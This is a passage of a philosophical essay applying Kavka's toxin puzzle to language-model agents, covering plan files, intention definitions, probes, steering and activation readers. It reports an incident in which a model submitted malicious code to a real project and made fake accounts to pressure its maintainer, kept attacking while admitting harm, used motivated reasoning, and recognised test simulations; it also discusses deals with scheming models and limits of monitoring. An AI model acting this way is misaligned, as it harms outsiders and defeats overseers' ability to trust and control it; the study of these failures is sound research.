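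The unpaid drinker's position changes in the same way if the billionaire comes back every year. Suppose she has a policy of drinking whether or not she is paid, and has received the million in nine of the past ten years. Even after ten illnesses, she is $8,900,000 better off than without the policy, so Gauthier would tell her to drink in the unlucky year as well. He and the policy selector still disagree about a single offer, but here they would agree, at least until a run of bad luck used up her gains.

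Gauthier doesn't allow a policy to include an *apocalyptic* threat, one whose failure would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could ever make up for. If she had to carry out such a threat, she would be worse off than if she had never threatened anyone, so she would have no reason to do so and couldn't sincerely make the threat. He acknowledges that he missed this limit when he defended nuclear deterrence, and that a sincere apocalyptic threat might have saved someone from serious misfortune. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that a person who follows it will do best as judged from every point in her life.

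Parfit (2001) reports in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier once accepted that the man with the coconut should ignore the threat, even knowing that the bomb would kill both him and the person threatening him.

### A blackmailer who guesses wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares put an agent who follows FDT in a similar position, using a case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT pay once blackmailed, so she knows she can safely blackmail them. Followers of FDT refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves them alone.

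Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that the agent will pay. An agent who pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000. An agent who refuses gets a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. Under FDT, the agent should therefore refuse, even when she has the letter, the program is running, and she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

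Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, which appears to be a slip for 0.11%. Paying and refusing cost the same on average when the chance of error is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. Refusing costs an average of $1,100 at 0.11%, so paying is better, but only $110 at 0.011%.

At the lower rate in the paper's example, 0.09%, refusing saves the agent $100 on average but costs her $1 million in about one case in 1,100. The dollar figures stand for how much each outcome matters to her, so the size of the sums gives her no further reason for caution. The objection that she should base her decision on the letter she has received applies equally to the unpaid drinker, who gives up $10,000 where the blackmailed agent gives up $999,000.

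Gauthier thinks that a policy of resisting threats may be rational. But if the agent meets only one such blackmailer, Gauthier's test allows her to drop the policy when the letter arrives, because refusing would cost her $1,000,000 and having no policy would have cost her $1,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so the agent gets a letter and pays. If the policy had already saved her from 2,000 demands of $1,000 each, she would be better off for having had the policy even after losing the million, and Gauthier would tell her to refuse.

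Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who follows FDT does not want to switch to CDT when the letter comes. If her procedure allowed her to switch then, blackmailers would foresee it and target her more often. The same reasoning applies to the unpaid drinker, who might consider dropping her plan at noon. If her procedure let her drop it whenever the account was empty, the strict reader would never have considered paying her. So she keeps to her plan and drinks, knowing that the reader was wrong about her.

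## A language-model agent whose written plans are read

Many AI agents now write their plans in ordinary English, in files that anyone with access can read. Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to an agent built on a large language model, a neural network that writes text roughly one word at a time. The agent keeps a file of plans and writes out its reasoning before it acts. At midnight the intention reader opens these files, and the billionaire pays the million if they contain a plan to drink the toxin at noon.

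A computer program can't get sick, so let the toxin be software that damages some of the agent's stored work. Repairing the damage costs $10,000, and the agent's goal is to have as much money as possible.

### What lasts until noon

The agent gets from the offer to the vial in five steps:

1. In the evening it receives the offer as text. The model's *weights*, the numbers that its training fixed, turn this text into a probability for each possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.
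2. In this way the agent writes out some reasoning and adds "drink the toxin at noon" to its plan file.
3. A model can take in only so much text at once. When the record gets too long, the model writes a summary and the software discards the rest. Engineers call this *compaction*.
4. Overnight nothing runs.
5. At noon the software gives the model the summary, the plan file and the news that the money has arrived. The model works out from these what to do.

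Only the saved text and the weights need to last from midnight until noon. The weights are the same in every conversation, so they contain nothing about this particular offer. The plan file contains information about the offer, but it has no effect until the model reads it. Keeping the intention can therefore only mean that a model with these weights will drink the toxin after reading this text, without reconsidering whether to do so.

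A sleeping person isn't thinking about the toxin either, but her brain still holds the intention in some form. The agent at noon is more like someone who remembers nothing of the evening and finds a note in her own handwriting. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that people can commit themselves compared an earlier decision to advice from a close friend, which is almost literally true for this agent.

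Whether the note amounts to an intention depends on what the agent does with it. An intention guides further planning, so one can check whether the agent backs up the work that the toxin will damage. An intention also controls later conduct, so one can delete the note and see whether the agent acts differently at noon. If it would refuse with or without the note, the note does not control its conduct. Finally, an intention resists reconsideration, so one can check whether the agent reasons at noon about how to run the toxin or whether to run it.

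The same file can also be an intention for one model and not for another. Suppose the company that runs the agent replaces the model with a newer one at 6 a.m., and the new model treats old plans as less binding. The intention can then lapse even though nobody has edited the file.

The control over one's intentions that Fumagalli stresses doesn't help here, because the agent could write "drink" just as easily if it were going to refuse. A reader that accepts any file containing the right line accepts drinkers and refusers alike, so a − b is zero and drinking is never worth the damage.

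A better reader would start a copy of the model from the midnight files, tell it that the money has arrived and see what it does. That turns the text reader into one that runs the agent's program, with a complication. Because the software usually picks each word at random, the same file can lead to drinking on one run and refusing on the next. Suppose the agent drinks with probability d when it has been paid and never drinks otherwise. If the reader runs one copy and pays when the copy drinks, the agent can expect

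d × $1,000,000 − d² × $10,000,

since it suffers the damage only if both the copy and the agent drink. This comes to $299,100 when d is 0.3 and $990,000 when d is 1. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators always show the same sum, but two runs of a language model may share only their probabilities. A policy selector in this position is choosing d, and the best choice is still to drink every time.

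### Two definitions of intention for artificial agents

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been certain to cause the same outcome.

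The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π when it could have followed another policy, π′. It intends a set of outcomes Y if

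expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with the outcomes in Y held as they would be under π,

and no smaller set meets this condition. (The full definition also covers agents that intend different outcomes in different circumstances.)

An agent that writes "drink" and then drinks ends up with $990,000. If a second agent did neither but was certain to be paid anyway, it would have $1,000,000, which is better, so the payment is an intended outcome. If the second agent were certain only that the toxin would run anyway, it would lose $10,000, which is much worse, so the drinking is not an intended outcome. On this definition, the first agent writes the file with the intention of being paid, and the drinking is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

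The same is true of Spohn's drinker, whose single decision causes both the reading and the drinking. She gets $9,500. Someone who decided to refuse would do better if the reward were certain either way, and worse if only the drinking were certain. This is close to Kavka's complaint that the million is not a consequence of drinking and so can't be a reason for it. But the agent may still plan to drink, because a plan can include things that the agent doesn't aim at.

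Ward and colleagues argue that their definition captures commitment to plans because the agent chooses a whole policy, which commits it to its future decisions. This assumes that the agent will follow through, which is the point in dispute. They model only a single decision and leave problems with several decisions for later work.

Their definition also allows a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent behaves differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

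Someone could apply this test to the agent at noon by marking the toxin as already drunk in the plan file. If the agent then does not drink the toxin, that would suggest it was going to drink it to complete its list. Rudy-Hiller allows that some people have a similar motive and occasionally do things only because they have decided to.

The test is less reliable when the only way to guarantee an outcome is to add a sentence to the prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On the test, this would mean the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Telling the toxin agent that its payment is certain might also draw its attention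 to how pointless drinking the toxin will be.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, measures intention from what an agent's policy would do, and ignores its statements. Take some goal, and let P be the probability that the agent reaches it. Let Pmax be the probability for a policy that does its best to reach the goal, and Pmin the probability for one that does its best to avoid it. Then

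- *agency* = Pmax − Pmin
- *intention quotient* = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter, and so how much we can learn from its behaviour. Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that he had programmed to hit a pedestrian if it got the chance. The car hit the pedestrian on a wet road, beside a parked truck that blocked the view. Over the moments before the collision, the car's intention quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18. He had set the minimum agency for a verdict at 0.5, so the method required more evidence from variations of the scenario, such as a less slippery road.

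An agent is *committed* to a goal if, from some moment on, its intention quotient stays above a chosen threshold whenever the goal is feasible and not yet practically certain. In the toxin case, the agent can either drink or refuse at noon, so its agency is 1 and its intention quotient is the probability that it will drink. The plan file matters to the agent's commitment only if it affects that probability.

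| Agent | Reader that checks the file | What it intends by writing, according to Ward and colleagues | Cano Córdoba's intention quotient at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "drink", will drink | Pays | To be paid | 1 |
| Writes "drink", will refuse | Pays | To be paid | 0 |
| Writes nothing, will drink | Doesn't pay | Nothing, since it doesn't write | 1 |

Neither definition counts the file itself as an intention to drink. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish the sincere writer from the insincere one, because both write for the money. Cano Córdoba's measure does, but it gives the sincere writer the same score as an agent that hasn't thought about the toxin and will decide to drink when noon comes. It would also give a score of 1 to a machine that runs any software it finds. He accepts that aimless behaviour can look intentional by chance, and claims only to measure evidence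 of intention.

His measure is closer to McClennen's test than to Kavka's. Suppose an agent sincerely plans to drink but has a 60% chance of changing its mind in the morning. Kavka's billionaire would pay it, but its intention quotient is only 0.4, because the measure accounts for the likely change of mind.

### Editing an agent's notes

A security incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how saved text affects later conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In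 the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then edited the model's notes, roughly as one would want to edit the toxin agent's plan file. They cut off the record of the incident just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it compacted into a summary. They added statements to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program faked the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked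 it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

It took about four edits, on average, before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every observed run when it resumed the task, even after 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

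The plain instruction in the summary therefore changed the model's behavior much more than the added facts did. This is mildly encouraging for anyone reading an agent's plan files, since "drink the toxin at noon" is also an instruction. But the instruction not to attack agreed with everything else the researchers had added, while the instruction to drink will conflict with the news that the money has arrived.

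The persistent attacks could still help Mythos 5 complete its task, so it had a motive for continuing that didn't depend on having started. The toxin agent has no such motive at noon, so the attacks shouldn't be treated as a machine version of resolute choice.

The questions were also about whether the attack was harmful and within the rules, not whether the model was going to attack, so Mythos 5 didn't break its word when it attacked. It resembles Morauta's Emily, who intends to drink although she believes she ought not to. If a midnight reader found a page of reasoning about how foolish it would be to drink, it couldn't safely conclude that the agent would refuse.

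Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap in six of the seven models they compared, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The six frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three of the six. The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. So notes from the same incident led some models to attack but not another, as one would expect if the authority of a written plan depends on the model that reads it.

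They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or outside its task. Two agents that don't drink the toxin could differ in the same way if one had been prepared to drink it but couldn't get the program to run.

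### What the written reasoning reveals

A reader of plans would normally look at the reasoning too, to learn why the agent wrote "drink" and whether the reason will still matter at noon. Sometimes this works. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey", and asked the model to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and steered the conversation that way. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". The written plan matched what the model did, but this was one short demonstration with a harmless goal and no incentive to abandon it.

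The evidence from the AISI incident is less reassuring. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, though the same models could recognise the harm when asked. An agent's reasoning can therefore omit an important consideration that the agent would raise if asked directly. The toxin agent may still notice that drinking will be pointless at noon, even if its notes don't mention it.

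The reasons models give can also be bad. Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and often inferred that the maintainer was itself an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company, and every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it get on with its task.

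A model that tends to find arguments for whatever completes its task might do surprisingly well with Kavka's billionaire. One way to win, which Kavka considered irrational, is to talk yourself into believing that only drinkers get paid. The model could write an argument for that belief at midnight without meaning to deceive anyone. If the argument stayed in its notes and still convinced it at noon, it would drink. But by noon the money is safe and refusing serves the model's goal better, so it could just as easily find an argument for ignoring the note.

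Järviniemi and colleagues point out that their analysis relies heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they have no clear way to verify, and that their experiments cover only hacking tasks. Some models also recognized the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers couldn't be sure it would behave the same way in a real challenge. Someone who reads an agent's intentions in the toxin puzzle would face the same difficulty if they tested a copy of the agent in a simulated noon.

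### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

A model's views on decision theory might help predict what it will do at noon. Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for this purpose in 2024, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some questions test ability and have uncontroversial answers, while others test attitudes on which decision theorists disagree. They found that attitudes differed considerably between models, and that models that scored higher on the ability questions tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory.

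*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether language models cooperate with models like themselves. It measures how similar two models are by how often they choose the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. In one question, the model has to say whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask. A follower of evidential decision theory should buy one, for the same reason that she would pay to keep her bank balance hidden until noon in the toxin case.

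These are multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, and the AISI results are a reason not to assume a model would act on its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues' method would suit a direct test. Researchers could make the offer to a model, let it write its plan, discard everything except the saved files, and resume at noon with a bank statement showing the million. They could then repeat the noon step many times with the line "drink the toxin" left in, deleted or reversed. If the model drank in 80% of runs with the line and 5% without it, the line would function largely as an intention does. The researchers would also have to check whether the model still drank when its notes stated plainly that drinking would earn no more money. Otherwise it might be drinking because it had forgotten the terms, which Kavka's contract doesn't allow.

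### Paying an AI in advance

The closest practical case is a deal in which a developer rewards an AI system now for cooperating later. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' but which are too weak to get their way by force. The developer would offer such a system something it wants in return for cooperation. The system has to trust the developer if the reward comes afterwards. If the developer gives the reward first, the developer is in the position of the billionaire, or of the neighbour who helps Gauthier's farmer before he has helped her.

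Suppose a developer makes an irreversible $10,000 donation to a charity that a model chose, and the model promises that next month it will point out every flaw it can find in its own work. When the time comes, a model that would rather hide the flaws and judges acts only by their future consequences has no reason to keep its promise.

This developer has an easier task than the billionaire. It wants the cooperation itself, so it doesn't need to know whether the model has a genuine intention. If the flaws are worth $50,000 to the developer, paying is worthwhile as long as the model is more than 20% likely to keep its promise. The developer has no reason to forbid the incentives that Kavka's contract excludes. It can hold back half the payment until the work is done, or offer further deals only to models that have kept earlier ones. And since the promise benefits someone, a model that cares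 about honesty has a motive to keep it that the toxin drinker lacks.

By reading the model's text, the developer can verify that the model recorded the promise and described the terms correctly. The developer also controls the files, so it can make sure the record is there next month, whereas nobody can guarantee that a person will remember what she decided. But the text doesn't show how much the record will influence the model once the donation has gone through. To find that out, the developer would have to rehearse the situation, with the donation shown as complete, and count how often the model cooperates, though the model may recognise a rehearsal. If the developer retrains the model before the month is up, it will have to run the rehearsals again, because a model with different weights will be reading the promise.

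## A language model whose internal activations are read

Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the insides of neural networks, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents like these might decide whether to drink the toxin without writing anything about it, so the plan file might not show their decision. Suppose, then, that the billionaire's reader ignores the file and inspects the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Reading activations is the closest real equivalent to using Doctor X's brain scanner.

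A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Each revision can use the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones. The model then uses the last token's list to compute how likely each possible next token is.

If the agent does nothing overnight and the software keeps the full text of the evening, the same model will compute practically the same numbers for that text at noon. The news that the money has arrived comes later in the text, so this one-way flow prevents it from changing them. The model can then draw on the same state that the reader found at midnight. If the software has replaced the evening's text with a summary, the model no longer has that state, only the one it computes from the summary.

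### Predicting a choice before the reasoning

The simplest activation reader is a *probe*, a small statistical model that someone trains to predict one fact from a list of activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would use a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of such requests, let them reason in writing and recorded what they did. A probe takes the activations x from one layer at one token and computes

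probability of using a tool = σ(w · x),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w.

The probes used the activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would use a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model goes on to use a tool than to a random case where it doesn't, so guessing gets 0.5. The predictions got worse soon after the reasoning began and were almost perfect by the end. The predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

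A probe can predict a choice from activations that don't cause it, much as a barometer predicts rain. To test for a cause, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations. They averaged them over the cases where the model used a tool, subtracted the average over the cases where it didn't, and added a multiple of the difference while the model worked. Researchers call this *steering*. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions models made after reasoning, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

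In one example, the user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two AI judges agreed about how Qwen had justified 58 such reversals. In 53 of them, they judged that it had invented facts or wishes that the user never expressed. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have seen an argument for the decision, but would not have learned that steering caused it.

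These results fit Spohn's graph for the cerebroscope, in which one early decision causes both the reading and the act. Steering tests whether the decision causes the act. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning, so they didn't show that the state before the first word was enough to settle the choice. That stronger result is necessary if the scanner looks only at midnight.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on five other models, using questions with two possible answers. Before the reasoning began, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on whether a statement contained an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on the logic puzzles, so the models had probably not worked out those answers yet, in which case there was no decision for an intention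 reader to find.

Cox and colleagues also compared steering along the probe's direction with equally large pushes in random directions. The random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they had confused a model into guessing. Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers. Without this comparison, a changed answer would be weak evidence that they had found the internal state that produced the answer.

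In another of their experiments, which bears on changing one's mind, they replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis. The model changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So the models seldom needed their reasoning to answer these questions, but they often changed their answers when given a contrary argument that appeared to be their own.

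Likewise, a reader might correctly find at midnight that the toxin agent has decided to drink, but the agent might still decide at noon not to, on the grounds that drinking gains nothing. It would have earned the million from Kavka's billionaire but not from McClennen's.

### Tracing a planned word

A probe finds only what someone trained it to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from 30 million *features*, units that often stand for something a person can name, such as rabbits. They traced which features strengthened which others in producing a particular output. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested these links by turning features up or down in the original model.

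The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written the second line. When the researchers turned these down there and turned up a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely last word. Making the same change at the other tokens they tried had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time, and it usually wrote the rest of the line to lead up to that word.

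This is better evidence for an early plan than the tool experiments provide, because the researchers intervened at one moment and the effect appeared several words later. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, so a billionaire who relied on it would often be unable to tell whether the intention was present.

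Other models may carry information about a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the future rhyme at the line break, more clearly in the larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to produce the rhyme. The other models might have computed the rhyme again when producing it.

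*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The two findings needn't conflict, since strong enough steering may change an output through a state that the model doesn't normally depend on. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, studies models that do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Information about the task stays readable in those lists, but changing it just before the model starts to write has little effect on the text.

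If the toxin agent had a readable state that did not influence its behavior, it could win the million dollars without committing itself to drinking the toxin. The reader would find "drink at noon" in its activations even though it was going to refuse. Under policy selection, the agent should then take the money and refuse to drink.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a reader that reports in ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

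‖h − rebuilt h‖²

as small as possible, so a description that leaves out something important scores badly. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable because both models first practise on summaries of text, and because training penalises them for drifting too far from that style.

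For Claude Opus 4.6 and the carrot couplet, the method produced descriptions at the line break that mentioned a rabbit. To check for a cause, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and steered Opus with the difference at the line break. This worked about half the time, and in one case the "starving rabbit" became a "ferocious mouse".

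Perhaps the edit just made Opus more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no particular number. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, steered at a single token of the instructions, and got many more odd numbers. The unedited descriptions also portrayed Opus as weighing odd and even answers without having committed to either. An intention reader has to be able to tell whether an agent has decided or is still deliberating.

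The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text in front of the model, and further training doesn't make these rarer. When the model reads a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description might include a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at several tokens are also more reliable. The billionaire needs to know whether the agent has decided to drink, which is a detail. "The agent is thinking about the toxin deal" is a claim about the theme, and it is true whether or not the agent has decided to drink.

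In the December 2026 update, Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which covers monitoring in general, describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Kavka's cognitive scientist had no doubts about Doctor X's machine, but current methods for reading activations do not justify that confidence.

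### Asking the model what it meant

A model might also report on its own earlier states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it.

In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, the researchers inserted an out-of-place answer, "bread," into a conversation as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers repeated the conversation but added a representation of bread to the activations before the inserted answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

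The model apparently consults its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own. An agent with its full text intact could therefore use a trace of its midnight thoughts at noon. But the experiment also shows that such reports can easily be wrong, since the model never chose to say "bread". A model can have bread in mind without planning to say "bread", and an agent that had spent the evening thinking about the toxin might mistakenly conclude at noon that it had meant to drink it.

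Other studies suggest that models notice interference better than they identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports that models detect an added concept at a moderate rate and never report one when nothing has been added. It traces this ability largely to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) finds that large open models can tell that something is wrong without reliably knowing what, and often guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". The billionaire needs to know which act the agent has in mind, so he would do better to inspect its activations than to ask it.

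### A plan or a prediction

A language model learns to write by predicting text, so its "rabbit" state might be only a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit". That would not be an intention, just as a traveller who expects to get seasick doesn't intend to.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test. A model plans a word only if the same internal representation helps cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. For example, they represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it, and removing that representation changes the "an". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Haiku's "rabbit" features did help prepare the line, because they also promoted "like", the word that introduces the comparison. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features,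 Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

An idle forecast wouldn't do this, but a forecast that the model acts on might, just as someone who expects to be seasick packs a bag. Researchers could tell a forecast from an intention by making the expected ending harder to reach, for example by forcing the second line of the couplet to begin with words about the weather. If the state is a forecast, it should shift to whatever ending has become most likely, but if it is an intention, Haiku should look for another way to end on "rabbit", at least while a reasonable one exists.

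The poem study also leaves it unclear whether Haiku had settled on a word at the line break, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active there. A person considering two restaurants doesn't yet intend to eat at either. The experiments provide good evidence that the state guides further planning and controls conduct, as Bratman requires of an intention, but hardly any that it resists reconsideration, because nothing in a couplet would give Haiku a reason to reconsider.

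### What a measured accuracy is worth

Drinking is the better policy when (a − b)M > c, where a and b are the chances that a drinker and a refuser get a "yes". A probe's AUROC does not determine either chance, because both depend on the cut-off score the billionaire demands. But it does set a lower bound on the largest value of a − b he can get by choosing the cut-off.

Suppose that the largest gap is g. Then a is never more than b + g, and the area under a graph of a against b can be at most 1 − (1 − g)²/2. AUROC is that area, so

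g ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

The tool probes had an AUROC above 0.9, which implies a gap of at least 0.55. With a prize of $1,000,000, that gap is worth at least $550,000, far more than the $10,000 of damage the toxin does. Even an AUROC of 0.69, the lowest that Cox and colleagues found for logic puzzles, implies a gap of at least about 0.21, worth $210,000. If present-day probes were as accurate in the toxin puzzle, they would make drinking the better policy.

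These results may not carry over here. The tool probes were trained on cases in which the model acted soon after the reading and nothing happened in between to make its plan pointless. In such cases, planning to use a tool and then using it nearly always go together, so a probe can do well by detecting either. In the toxin case, an agent may plan at midnight to drink the toxin, then refuse at noon.

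Suppose a probe gives a positive result for 95% of agents that have the plan at midnight and for 5% of those that don't. Every drinker has the plan, and so does a share s of the refusers. Then a is 0.95, b is 0.05 + 0.9s, and the gap is 0.9 × (1 − s).

| Share of refusers with the plan at midnight (s) | a − b | Value of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | $900,000 |
| 50% | 0.45 | $450,000 |
| 99% | 0.009 | $9,000 |
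| 100% | 0 | $0 |

Drinking stops being worthwhile when s passes about 98.9%. To apply this threshold, an agent choosing its own policy needs the value of s for agents that reason as it does. If Kavka is right, a clear-headed reasoner who is going to refuse can't have a plan to drink, so s is zero. If a language model can represent a plan to drink without checking whether it will keep to it, s could be close to 100% for that model. A policy selector would then refuse. So would a resolute chooser that knew this at midnight, since its best plan would be to let the reader find the representation and then not drink the toxin. We can't infer s from a probe's accuracy on ordinary plans.

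### A plan that stops being useful

The plans in these experiments mostly last for a single response, and the model has no reason to drop them. For example, after Haiku has written "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" is still a good way to finish the line.

One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes a little closer. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus had already worked out the correct answer, 491, while reading the question. It reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Feature tracing confirmed that Opus relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's. The earlier answer persisted despite the conflicting result, but it was also correct, so Opus had a good reason to keep it.

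To read an intention that the model later has reason to drop, researchers could split a task between two messages. The first would explain the offer, and the reading would take place at the end of it. The second would report the payment and ask the model to run the toxin or leave it alone. The experiment could have three versions:

- Running the toxin is still useful when the second message arrives.
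- Running it has become pointless, and the model had no warning of this.
- Running it has become pointless, as the first message said it would.

Only the last version matches Kavka's puzzle. The researchers would train a probe on the first version and score it separately on the others, running the second message many times from each starting point. They would also steer the model's activations during the first message alone. If steering changed how often the model ran the toxin after the second message, and random changes of the same size to the activations didn't, this would show that the early state has a lasting influence on the choice.

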